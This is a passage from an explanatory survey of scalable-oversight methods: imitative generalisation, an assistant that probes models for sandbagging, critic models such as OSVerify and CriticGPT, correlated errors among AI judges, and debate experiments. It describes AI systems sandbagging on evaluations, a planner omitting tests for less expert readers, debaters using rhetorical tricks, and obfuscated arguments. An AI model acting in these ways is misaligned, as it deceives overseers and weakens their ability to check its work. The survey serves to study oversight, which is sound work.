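People would also have to judge how plausible a whole handbook is, which is much harder than judging a sentence. Researchers have measured people's priors for single quantities. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) compares GPT-4's priors with those earlier results on coin flips, human lifespans and the time it takes to bake a cake. But a handbook on additives could contain a thousand claims that depend on one another.

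Those dependencies can matter more than the claims. If a chemist gives each of a thousand claims a 99 percent chance of being true and the claims are independent, the chance that all are true is about 0.004 percent. If they all restate the same fact, the chance is 99 percent. On a log scale, the two handbooks are about ten points apart, which is more than the gap between theories A and B.

Irving shows that nobody can simply sort the claims into independent groups. He imagines several rewordings of a sentence about huskies and one sentence about red tomatoes. The rewordings are true or false together, and the tomato sentence is independent of them. But a language model could also produce a long chain of sentences that shifts gradually from huskies to tomatoes. Each sentence would be closely related to its neighbors, so there would be no natural place to divide the chain.

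Irving hopes that people could judge small groups of claims and combine the results into a probability for the whole, but the probabilities of small groups don't always determine the probability of the whole. An example like one in *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a roll of a four-sided die. The first claim is that the result is 1 or 2, the second that it is 1 or 3, and the third that it is 2 or 3. Any two of these claims are both true a quarter of the time, but all three can never be true together. If the third claim is instead that the result is 1 or 4, each pair still has a probability of a quarter, but all three are true whenever the die shows 1. A chemist who checked a handbook two claims at a time could therefore accept claims that cannot all be true.

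In the same document, Rohin Shah worries that more capable models would find more ways to exploit such gaps. Irving replies that an imperfect method can still be safe if its errors have known limits. For example, engineers rely on calculations with rounded numbers because they can prove how much error the rounding can cause in certain results. No model, however intelligent, can find an input that exceeds a proven limit. Nobody has yet worked out comparable limits for judgements about large bodies of claims, and Irving says he is not sure the scheme works.

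It would be easier to ask people which of two handbooks is more plausible, or whether a change improves one. Their answers may be enough to guide the search in the right direction, but the score also depends on how much more plausible one handbook is than the other. If the chemists favored A over B by three points instead of six, B would overtake A at the 26th result instead of the 51st.

Some people object that human priors are unreliable even for simple statements, which is why science relies on experiments. This is a good reason to collect more data, but somebody still has to choose among the theories that fit the data. If the chemists don't choose using their own prior, with whatever help they can get, the choice will usually depend on the network's prior.

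### Knowledge that the handbook leaves out

The final forecasts can be only about as good as those of people with a good handbook, though that could still be very good. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares it to letting someone consult Wikipedia for several hours before each answer. But a chemistry model may recognise promising molecules from patterns that no chemist can name, and the company would lose any of that skill it could not put into the handbook. The company might then prefer the unreadable model, especially if its competitors used one.

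The search rewards only knowledge that helps predict the labelled data, which is a more serious gap for the battery plan. None of the company's 300 trials recorded gas, so a claim about gas would not improve the fit. Adding any uncertain claim also makes the handbook as a whole slightly less likely to be true. The highest-scoring handbook would therefore leave gas out, even if the model had learned a lot about it from published research. To include that knowledge, the company would have to add gas measurements to D, perhaps from published experiments.

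Few experiments have tested imitative generalisation, and no published one seems to test the full scheme on a problem like this. Barnes, Irving and *Notes on Learning the Prior* all rely on thought experiments. Computer models of human learning carry out a small version of the search. They propose short rules in plain language and weigh each rule's prior against its fit to a few examples. With around 50 candidate rules, they can reproduce how people generalise. But each of these rules fits in a sentence, which avoids most of the difficulties of a handbook with a thousand claims.

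### Assistants trained on programs

In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Transluce, an organisation that studies how to oversee AI systems, proposes a more specialised way to give people knowledge they lack. It wants to train an assistant that answers questions about another AI model, such as when that model *sandbags*, or deliberately performs below its ability.

The assistant would learn from experiments written as Python programs. To test for sandbagging, a program generates a batch of tasks and gives them to the model twice, once with a notice that this is a safety evaluation and once without. A second language model rates the skill of each reply from 0 to 10. The program reports whether the notice lowered the average by more than 1.5 points, then prints a description of the tasks. The assistant trains by predicting each line of this output from the lines before it. Since the result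 comes before the description, the assistant has to work out which kinds of task would produce a drop in skill. Running the program supplies the correct answer, so no person has to label anything.

Transluce wants about 100,000 such programs, based on experiments described in machine learning papers, and about 10,000 inputs for each. Further training would reward the assistant for finding rare behaviors in realistic conditions. A reply half in Spanish does not show that the model switches languages spontaneously if the user asked for it. The reward would therefore depend on a judge's verdict, how ordinary the request is, and how likely the model is to give that reply. In the finished system, a person would ask a question in plain language. The assistant would write a program that makes the question precise, suggest inputs, and let the person run the program and inspect the results.

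The plan begins with single tasks, about 10,000 training examples and models of up to 8 billion parameters. The next step is to test whether training on about 100 different tasks improves performance on each one, before moving on to millions of examples. The proposal reports no results.

An earlier assistant from the same group offers some evidence that training on specialised data helps. It describes which inputs activate a given part of a neural network, and it was rewarded in training for descriptions that let another model predict the real activity. Handbooks in imitative generalisation face a similar test, except that here the reader is a model. The assistant was built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and did better than GPT-4, which was probably much larger. Its developers acknowledge that it may have learned to write descriptions that suit the particular model reading them, although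 the higher-scoring descriptions also looked better to them when they checked some by hand.

Transluce writes that its training data can never be wrong because they come from running the code. The data do correctly record what each program prints, but a program may still fail to measure what its author intended. For example, the sandbagging program reports how another language model rated the replies, and that model may misjudge them. The choice of inputs also raises the problem of the prior again. If the programs mostly use strange tasks, the assistant will become biased toward strange explanations, and Transluce warns that unnatural inputs could lead to poor conclusions.

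The approach suits AI models because developers can run them thousands of times a day. A company could write similar programs that simulate batteries, but a simulation that leaves out gas would teach the assistant nothing about it. To learn from real cells, the assistant would have to wait 650 days for each full-length result.

The manager could still use such an assistant to examine the planner. The assistant might write a program that requests 100 battery plans, telling the planner that an electrochemist will review half of them and a manager with no training in chemistry the rest. Suppose 45 of the 50 plans for the electrochemist include a storage test, but only 30 of the 50 for the manager do. She would then have good reason to think the planner leaves out tests when told its reader is less expert, and she could ask for a storage test without knowing what it might find.

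## Searching a plan for errors with critic models

A *critic* is a model that looks for errors in another model's output. The battery manager could use one to list possible errors in each plan. She still could not tell whether the plan would work, but she would have narrower questions to answer. If one possible error is that the additive may release gas in the heat, she can have an engineer warm a few charged cells and check for gas.

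### Early critics

OpenAI tested this idea on short texts before applying it to code. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries. People who saw the models' criticisms found about 50 percent more flaws than people who worked alone. Some writers had planted a flaw in their summary to mislead the reader, and assisted readers found these flaws 50 percent more often.

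Saunders and colleagues also compared a model's ability to tell good answers from bad ones with its ability to explain what was wrong. They saw no clear sign that larger models were closing the gap, so a model may have relevant knowledge that it does not put into a criticism. An empty list of errors from a critic is therefore only weak evidence that the plan is sound.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic trained on computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then rated several criticisms of the altered code, and the critic learned to write the kind they rated highly. Planting the bugs helped because the raters knew what was wrong, and otherwise might have been unable to tell whether an obscure objection was correct.

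On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the models' criticisms to human ones in 63 percent of cases. The models also caught more bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per example. But the critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, and longer criticisms identified more real bugs but also more imaginary ones. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

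### How OSVerify finds and confirms errors

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, separate searching for errors from confirming them. Their procedure, OSVerify, screens mathematical solutions before a human expert reads them.

1. A model splits the solution into two consecutive parts and may split each part again. This gives up to seven pieces: the whole text, two halves and four quarters.
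2. A *proposer* looks for errors in each piece, with the problem and the full solution in view. For every possible error it states where the error is, why the passage is wrong and how this affects the result.
3. A *validator* reads the problem, the full solution and one proposed error. It labels the error as not real, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times, and the share of "substantial" verdicts becomes the error's score.
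4. The solution's score is the highest score among its errors. If that reaches a chosen threshold, OSVerify rejects the solution. Otherwise an expert reviews it.

Suppose the proposer finds three possible errors in the battery plan. The plan lists the wrong price for a solvent, the additive may dissolve the membrane between the electrodes, and heat may be a poor substitute for aging. The validator calls these substantial in 0, 2 and 14 of its 16 attempts, respectively. The plan's score is the highest of the three, 14/16 or 0.875, so a threshold of 0.8 would reject it. Averaging the three scores would give only 0.33 and hide the serious problem.

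Using the highest score makes sense because one serious error can ruin a solution, but it also means that one wrongly confirmed objection can get a sound plan rejected. If the proposer raises 20 false objections to a sound plan and the validator wrongly confirms each with a probability of 1 percent, the plan has an 18 percent chance of rejection, assuming independent mistakes. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would require the validator to confirm only about one false objection in 390.

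Nie and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b judge both whole solutions and single objections in research-level mathematics. It scored a random invalid solution as more doubtful than a random valid one 68 percent of the time, and it ranked a random substantial error above a random harmless one 90 percent of the time. This supports the idea that a named error is easier to judge than a whole solution. The comparison is imperfect because people labelled the solutions while GPT-6 Astra labelled the objections.

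They also trained the validator on 1,687 proposed errors. They labeled any objection to a correct solution harmless. For incorrect solutions, a model that could see the official answer labeled each objection serious or harmless. The validator did not see the official answer and was rewarded when its verdict matched the label. A company would need something similar to an official answer to train a validator for its own field.

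### How many plans the expert has to read

Nie and colleagues measure OSVerify's two kinds of mistake with separate rates. The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of valid solutions that it rejects. The *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of invalid solutions that it rejects. A critic that rejected everything would have a perfect TNR but be useless, so they set a limit on the FNR, such as 5 percent, and look for the highest TNR within it.

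If p is the share of candidates that are valid, the average number of reviews for each valid candidate kept is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

The 1 stands for the review of the valid candidate, and the fraction is the number of invalid candidates that pass for each valid one that passes.

Suppose a planner writes 1,000 plans, of which 20 would work, so p is 2 percent. A critic with an FNR of 5 percent keeps 19 of those 20. The table uses the TNRs that Nie and colleagues report for gpt-oss-120b on Putnam100, a set of solutions to university competition problems. "Voting" means the model judges each whole solution 16 times and rejects it if enough verdicts are negative.

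| Method | TNR | Bad plans that pass | Reviews per good plan kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic (keeps all 20 good plans) | 0% | 980 | 50 |
| Voting | 38.4% | 604 | 33 |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 290 | 16 |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 102 | 6 |

If the company's outside electrochemist needs two hours to review each plan, finding one good plan takes about 66 hours with voting, 33 with OSVerify and 13 with the trained validator. Only about 6 percent of the plans that pass OSVerify would work, and about 16 percent of those that pass the trained validator, so the manager should not treat a pass as an approval.

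Extra computation does not explain the difference. Raising the number of votes from 16 to 64 left voting's TNR at about 40 percent. When each method could use roughly 128,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per solution, the best settings gave a TNR of 41 percent for voting, 86 percent for OSVerify and 95 percent with the trained validator.

### Results on research problems

The improvement was smaller on harder mathematics. FirstProof-Eval contains 94 human and model solutions to 20 research-level problems, all labeled by people. When allowed to reject at most 5 percent of valid solutions, gpt-oss-120b rejected 35.9 percent of invalid ones by voting, 58.0 percent with OSVerify and 62.3 percent with the trained validator. If 2 percent of candidates were valid, an expert would have to read about 34 solutions for each valid one kept with voting, 23 with OSVerify and 20 with the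 trained validator.

Nie and colleagues used fairly weak models in these tests to imitate problems that a verifier could not reliably solve. For actual research papers, they used stronger commercial models to review 11 preprints from OpenAI, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. OSVerify found mistakes in all 11. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions held after revision.

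OSVerify also found mistakes in papers that mathematicians had submitted to journals or already published, and Nie and colleagues report that the original authors confirmed errors and revised their work. Nie and colleagues do not say that the OpenAI authors did the same. They also give no count of false objections for either group of papers, so it is unclear how much time experts spent finding the real mistakes.

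In another case, OSVerify found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed the mistake. The result is striking, but Shurui Liu, one of OSVerify's developers, is also an author of the proof.

### Setting the threshold

To reproduce these results, a company needs some plans whose outcomes it already knows, because it has to choose the score at which to reject a plan. Nie and colleagues used the test solutions to choose the thresholds for their main results. Putnam100 has only 50 valid solutions, so a 5 percent limit on false rejections allows just two, and a single difficult solution can change the threshold.

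They also ran a more realistic test, setting the threshold using 100 other valid solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting rejected none, because no possible number of negative votes was high enough to meet the target.

By the same method, the manager would need at least 45 plans that worked to be 90 percent confident that the critic rejects no more than 5 percent of good plans. If the true rate were 5 percent, the chance that 45 good plans would all pass is 0.95^45, or just under 10 percent. With exactly 45, she would have to set the threshold above the highest score among them. A fifth of the company's latest trials succeeded, so its 300 past trials may include about 60 suitable plans. But people wrote those plans, and a critic may score a model's plans differently.

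### Invented errors

A critic that raises many false objections may take more time than it saves. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested models on 83 published papers with 91 known errors, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 percent of the errors, and only 6.1 percent of the errors it reported matched known ones. Some of the rest may have been real mistakes that nobody had recorded. Across eight separate runs, models rarely found the same errors again, so a single run is a poor test of what a critic can find.

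Newer systems appear to invent far fewer errors. According to *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, a 2026 presentation at Stanford, human experts confirmed 263 of 316 sampled findings from AI audits, or 83.2 percent. This figure does not measure how many errors the audits missed. In the same presentation, 49.4 percent of respondents agreed that an AI reviewer had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught. The presentation also lists a tendency to overemphasise minor issues, as the AI reviewers did in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

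### Missing steps

A critic that examines a plan one passage at a time can easily overlook a missing test. OSVerify addresses this by letting the proposer report incompleteness only when it reads the whole solution, because a single part will always lack things that appear elsewhere, and objecting to their absence would be a false alarm.

PhD-level experts missed such an omission in Hard2Verify, a set of 200 model-written solutions. They had marked every step of one solution as correct, so it counted as valid. Nie and colleagues noticed that, although each step was fine, the solution left out half of the required proof. The official solution takes a full page to establish that half.

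The critic could recognise this gap because the problem stated what a complete answer must prove. The manager's request for "an additive that makes cells last longer" does not mention hot cars. She could add a list of how the company's earlier products failed and ask the critic which test in the plan covers each failure. If the list includes a swollen cell, the critic can report the missing storage test as an error. A new kind of failure would still be missing from both the list and the plan.

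### Critics that share the planner's mistakes

A critic is least useful where it would have made the same mistake as the planner. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

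Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They also had nine models judge other models' answers, and the judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. This remained true after they controlled for each model's accuracy. They measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, so the effect may differ for long plans.

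Choosing a critic from a different model family than the planner helps somewhat. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as solvers and checkers of problems in subjects including mathematics, logic and science. Results improved most when the checker came from another family and least when a model checked its own work. Better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. If the company's planner is a Claude model, a critic from another developer is probably the better choice.

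Adding more critics helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

A panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even a very large panel would be equivalent to no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

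Some of these "errors" concern ambiguous sentences, where the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. But other tests give similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or random starting point of training did not eliminate the shared errors.

Models also share errors in specialised fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right.

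That last figure suggests that several critics would be better used to collect objections than to vote. OSVerify needs only one proposer to flag a fault, so critics that tend to miss different faults could each add objections to the list. The validator then has to pick out the correct ones, and it may share the misconception that made the other critics miss the fault. Nie and colleagues used the same model as proposer and validator in most of their tests. The manager could collect objections from several dissimilar models and ask the electrochemist to check any serious objection that only one model raised, even if the validator rejected it.

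### When the text is a plan

A validator can often settle an objection to a proof by reasoning, because everything it needs is in the proof or in known mathematics. But whether a new additive releases gas depends on chemistry that perhaps nobody has measured. If the validator rates this objection as substantial in 14 of 16 attempts, its judgment is consistent but may still be wrong. The manager will get more from the list of objections if she has the decisive ones that are cheapest to test checked by experiment before she approves or rejects the plan.

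The review formula also assumes that an expert can recognise a valid candidate by reading it. A mathematician can usually do this with a proof, given enough time. For the battery plan, only a trial can settle how long the cells last, so the formula gives the number of trials per successful plan, and 16 two-year trials cost far more than 16 reviews.

The validator's instructions also need to change. For research-level proofs, Nie and colleagues told it to treat a missing argument as minor if the solution gave a coherent route to the result and nobody had found a specific reason why that route fails. This is reasonable for mathematicians, who often leave out details. If the manager kept the rule, "nobody has tested whether the cells release gas" could count as minor, since nobody has shown that they do. For faults that could injure customers, she should tell the validator that a missing test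 is enough to stop the plan.

An error in a plan is often a reason to revise it. The mistakes in the OpenAI preprints did not overturn their main conclusions, and a battery plan that lacks a storage test may be good once someone adds the test. The company might accept a plan with a 30 percent chance of success if the trial is cheap and harmless, but a proof with a 70 percent chance of a fatal error does not yet establish its result. The seriousness of an objection therefore depends partly on how much expense or harm failure would cause, which the manager can judge better than the critic.

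### Testing critics on known flaws

To find out what a critic misses, researchers need flawed work in which experts have marked the errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of such work.

| Group | Examples that experts judged reliable | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 222 | Medical exam questions |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 382 | Difficult science questions |
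| Modified TheoremQA | 190 | Questions that require theorems |
| Python650 | 1,266 | Arguments for and against computer programs |
| CELS | 372 | Law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban |

Recchia and colleagues score a critic separately on whether it calls a solution flawed and whether it names the error that the experts found. A critic can get the verdict right for the wrong reason. One part of the programming data consists entirely of arguments in which the verdict on a program is right but the errors are misidentified. At the battery company, a critic might reject the plan over the price of a solvent. The planner would then correct the price and resubmit the plan, still without the missing storage test.

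In most of the groups, another language model decides whether the critic's explanation matches the expert's, and that model can make mistakes. Expert labels can be wrong too. When Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify, they concluded that five of the 42 solutions labelled valid were invalid, and a human expert agreed. A perfect critic would have rejected those five, giving it an apparent FNR of 12 percent, more than twice the 5 percent limit.

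Other researchers collect real mistakes instead of planting them. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* uses errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tests critics on papers withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv. Such errors resemble those a reviewer meets in practice, but they come from finished papers, not from plans that have yet to be carried out.

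The company could make its own test set, as McAleese and colleagues did. A chemist would take plans that worked, remove a necessary test from some, insert a wrong assumption into others, and record each change. If the critic finds 15 of 50 planted omissions, the manager knows not to rely on it for missing tests. She would learn less from a good score, because the chemist can plant only the kinds of fault that people at the company already know about.

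## Judging a plan through questioning and debate

A critic's list of objections gives the battery manager only the case against a plan. The planner may have a good answer to an objection, or one that merely sounds good, and she often can't tell which. Researchers have tested two ways of letting a model argue its case. In *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer and a judge may question it. In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do.

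### Why an honest debater should win

Both procedures start from a question with two possible answers, such as whether charged cells with the new additive will release gas in a hot car. The debaters know the field and read each other's arguments. The judge can't work out the answer herself, but she reads both sides and in some versions asks questions. The debaters speak in turn or write at the same time, usually for a fixed number of rounds, and then the judge picks an answer. In training, developers would reward the debater whose answer she picks.

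Consultancy resembles asking a chatbot to defend its own answer, except that in most experiments researchers assign the consultant an answer, which is wrong half the time. In *open consultancy*, the model chooses which answer to defend.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, on the premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. A dishonest debater has to say something false somewhere in its argument, and its opponent can keep challenging that part until the dispute narrows to one small claim that the judge can check. If every exchange halves the disputed part of an argument, ten exchanges reduce about 1,000 steps to one.

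Suppose one model defends the battery plan and another opposes it. The defender says the plan needs no storage test, because a published paper found no gas from this additive at 70 °C. The opponent replies that gas forms where the additive touches a charged electrode, and that the researchers heated the additive alone. The defender points to a later experiment in the same paper, which used complete cells. The opponent answers that those cells were only half charged. The manager opens the paper, reads that the researchers charged the cells to 50 percent, and decides for the opponent.

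She still doesn't know whether the cells will release gas, but she has learned that the defender's evidence doesn't cover fully charged ones. In a consultancy she would have heard only that the paper reported no gas. She could have asked about the charge, but only if she had known it mattered.

### When nobody can find the false step

This reasoning assumes that the honest debater can find the false claim. Suppose the defender instead lists 200 possible side reactions and claims that each is too slow to matter. The opponent knows that similar cells have swollen, so it is confident that at least one claim is false. But finding it would take months of calculation. If the opponent challenges a claim at random, it will probably pick a true one and lose. The defender may not know which claim is false either, so questioning it may not help.

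In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither side can find the flaw. Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments arose naturally in debate experiments. The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every long argument, because many honest arguments are long too.

An earlier proposal required debaters to write out the whole argument in a form people could check. An honest debater can then win efficiently, but it has to answer every possible objection in advance, and debate loses its main advantage, which is that only the disputed part needs to be examined. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps that advantage by giving the two models different jobs.

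1. The *prover* splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The *estimator* gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The two models repeat the process on that subclaim, until they reach a question small enough for a person to judge.

The prover now has to find the mistake. An estimator that predicts one false claim among the 200 can give each claim a 99.5 percent probability of being true. A prover that can't identify the false claim can't show that any of these estimates is too low. The 0.5 percent chances of error add up to 100 percent across the 200 claims, so the estimates are consistent with one claim always being false, and the argument fails even though neither model has found the flaw.

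Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computation comparable to the prover's. They construct the estimator by having the prover play repeatedly against itself, so the guarantee requires an estimator that adapts to a particular prover. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if the prover can split its claim into solvable subclaims in a *stable* way, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities do not greatly change the conclusion.

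A prover does better with overlapping evidence than with a long chain of claims, because a small drop in confidence in each claim greatly weakens the chain. If a plan needs ten independent claims to be true, lowering the probability of each from 99 to 94 percent cuts the chance that all ten are true from 90 to 54 percent. If the plan relies instead on three independent safety tests, any two of which would be enough, lowering the reliability of each from 90 to 85 percent reduces the chance that at least two work by only three points, from 97 to 94 percent.

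The prover may be unable to find a stable argument for some true claims. The procedure rejects these claims because it can't distinguish them from false claims with unstable arguments. The manager would lose some sound plans, but a dishonest prover would gain nothing by making its argument unstable.

The proof also assumes that people answer the small questions correctly, and it covers only questions for which a checkable proof exists whichever way the answer turns out. Nobody can write such a proof today about whether the battery plan's cells will last 1,300 cycles. An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the error.

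### Experiments with human judges

These proofs do not show how well people judge, but several experiments have tested that directly. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom doubted it. The participants judged claims from a set of 121 factual claims about the disease, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o argued from reference sources for three rounds, and the judges could ask questions.

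Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while in consultancy it fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. The people who accepted the consensus did worst with a consultant, and their accuracy fell from 63.4 to about 56 percent. The sceptics improved under both procedures, and the difference between the two could have been due to chance.

A consultant could be very persuasive, whether right or wrong. Three in four judges who started out wrong switched to the correct answer when the consultant argued for it, and half of those who started out right gave it up when the consultant argued against it. The judges were also overconfident. Their Brier score (where lower is better) was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering "50 percent" would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

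*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar topics, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one question. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of at most 100 words each. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent with consultancy. The debate group happened to start below chance, so the rise of 16 points may overstate the benefit. A separate group read a debate on one question and then answered a related one. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from guessing.

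Several judges did better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of people who had read the same debate and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy. Groups were right 63.0 percent of the time before they talked and 62.2 percent afterwards. The manager might therefore ask a few colleagues to read a debate separately and vote before anyone discusses it.

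In both experiments the debaters argued without any instruction to manipulate the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, added manipulation. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of them, they rewrote one side's arguments to use a rhetorical trick: needless jargon, padding, a logical fallacy, or repeated appeals to the facts that side had presented first. They did this equally often for the right and the wrong side. Each of 369 people then read one debate, without the original story, and judged which suspect was guilty.

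The tricks moved judgments toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95 percent interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The four tricks had similar estimated effects, but the sample was too small to confirm any of them separately. Only 30 percent of judges could say which side had used a trick. Those who could were less likely to agree with that side, but they were no better at finding the culprit.

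Speaking order mattered even more. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. The manager could at least have half her judges read the debate in reverse order.

Confidence did not predict accuracy in this experiment. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. But in Carro and colleagues' study, people who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after a debate were right 74 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues' judges were right only about 52 percent of the time overall, so their debates probably gave readers little good reason to be confident. The manager can't tell which of these situations she is in until she has compared her judges' confidence with known outcomes.

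Liu and colleagues also looked at the explanations that 242 judges gave. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. Much of this gap may reflect differences between the stories. In the story of a stolen necklace, physical evidence pointed to the culprit, and judges who relied on it were right far more often than the others (85 percent versus 25 percent). In the easiest story, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

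The 8.6 points are probably more than average rhetoric would achieve, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it changed at least one of six AI judges' verdicts in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. But their debaters only followed instructions, and a model trained to win might find tricks that work better and are harder to notice.

### Deferring to a model that is usually right

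The manager will often know which answer the planner favors, and she may know that the planner is usually right. This can lead to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, and *automation bias*, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested for both biases in two studies where participants knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

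In one study, 192 people answered two-option questions outside their expertise, on which GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time. All of them could talk freely with the model, and half first read its arguments for both answers. Reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the other study, people read the model's long answers and checked them online, and half got the model's advice on how to check. After checking, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

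Careful checking can make a person less accurate than always trusting the model. A person who always trusts a model that is right 75 percent of the time is also right 75 percent of the time. If she instead catches half of the model's wrong answers but rejects a fifth of its right ones, she gains 12.5 percentage points, loses 15, and is right 72.5 percent of the time.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found that people using a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Part of the success may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model otherwise. That strategy stops working as oversight once the model knows everything the person knows. The published version, *Confirmation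 Bias* (2026), cautions that these results cover only simple procedures and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

### Weaker models as judges

People are too slow to judge every proposal in training, so developers would like a weaker but more trustworthy model to do it. Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Expanding a panel of AI judges from three to seven didn't reliably help.

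In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found larger gains on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a critic chose whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They measured the judge's success by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly.

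Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points over open consultancy in three of five model pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. This is the more valuable improvement for training, because each wrong approval teaches the planner that a flawed solution is acceptable.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two that failed, the critic and judge were about equally good at recognising correct solutions. Those judges did much less checking of their own once a critic joined in, and treated its objection as one more opinion to summarise. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the effects of these two differences from those of the models' general ability.

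Rebuttals made no measurable difference. A solution followed by one independent criticism gave the judge nearly all the benefit of a full debate. If this carries over to plans, the manager could skip the later rounds and spend the money on better critics. But none of the models had trained on debates, and such training might discourage false claims by leading models to expect a rebuttal.

### Why the experiments disagree

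One difference is whether the judge lacks information or the expertise to understand it. In several earlier experiments, which both Carro and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues review, the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. Debate helped those judges, partly because debaters could quote the relevant passages. When judges could see all the material themselves, debate helped less or not at all. The manager has both problems. She can open any paper the debaters cite, but she will not understand most of it. Debate is likely to help her when a chemistry dispute depends on something she can look up, such as how fully the researchers had charged their cells.

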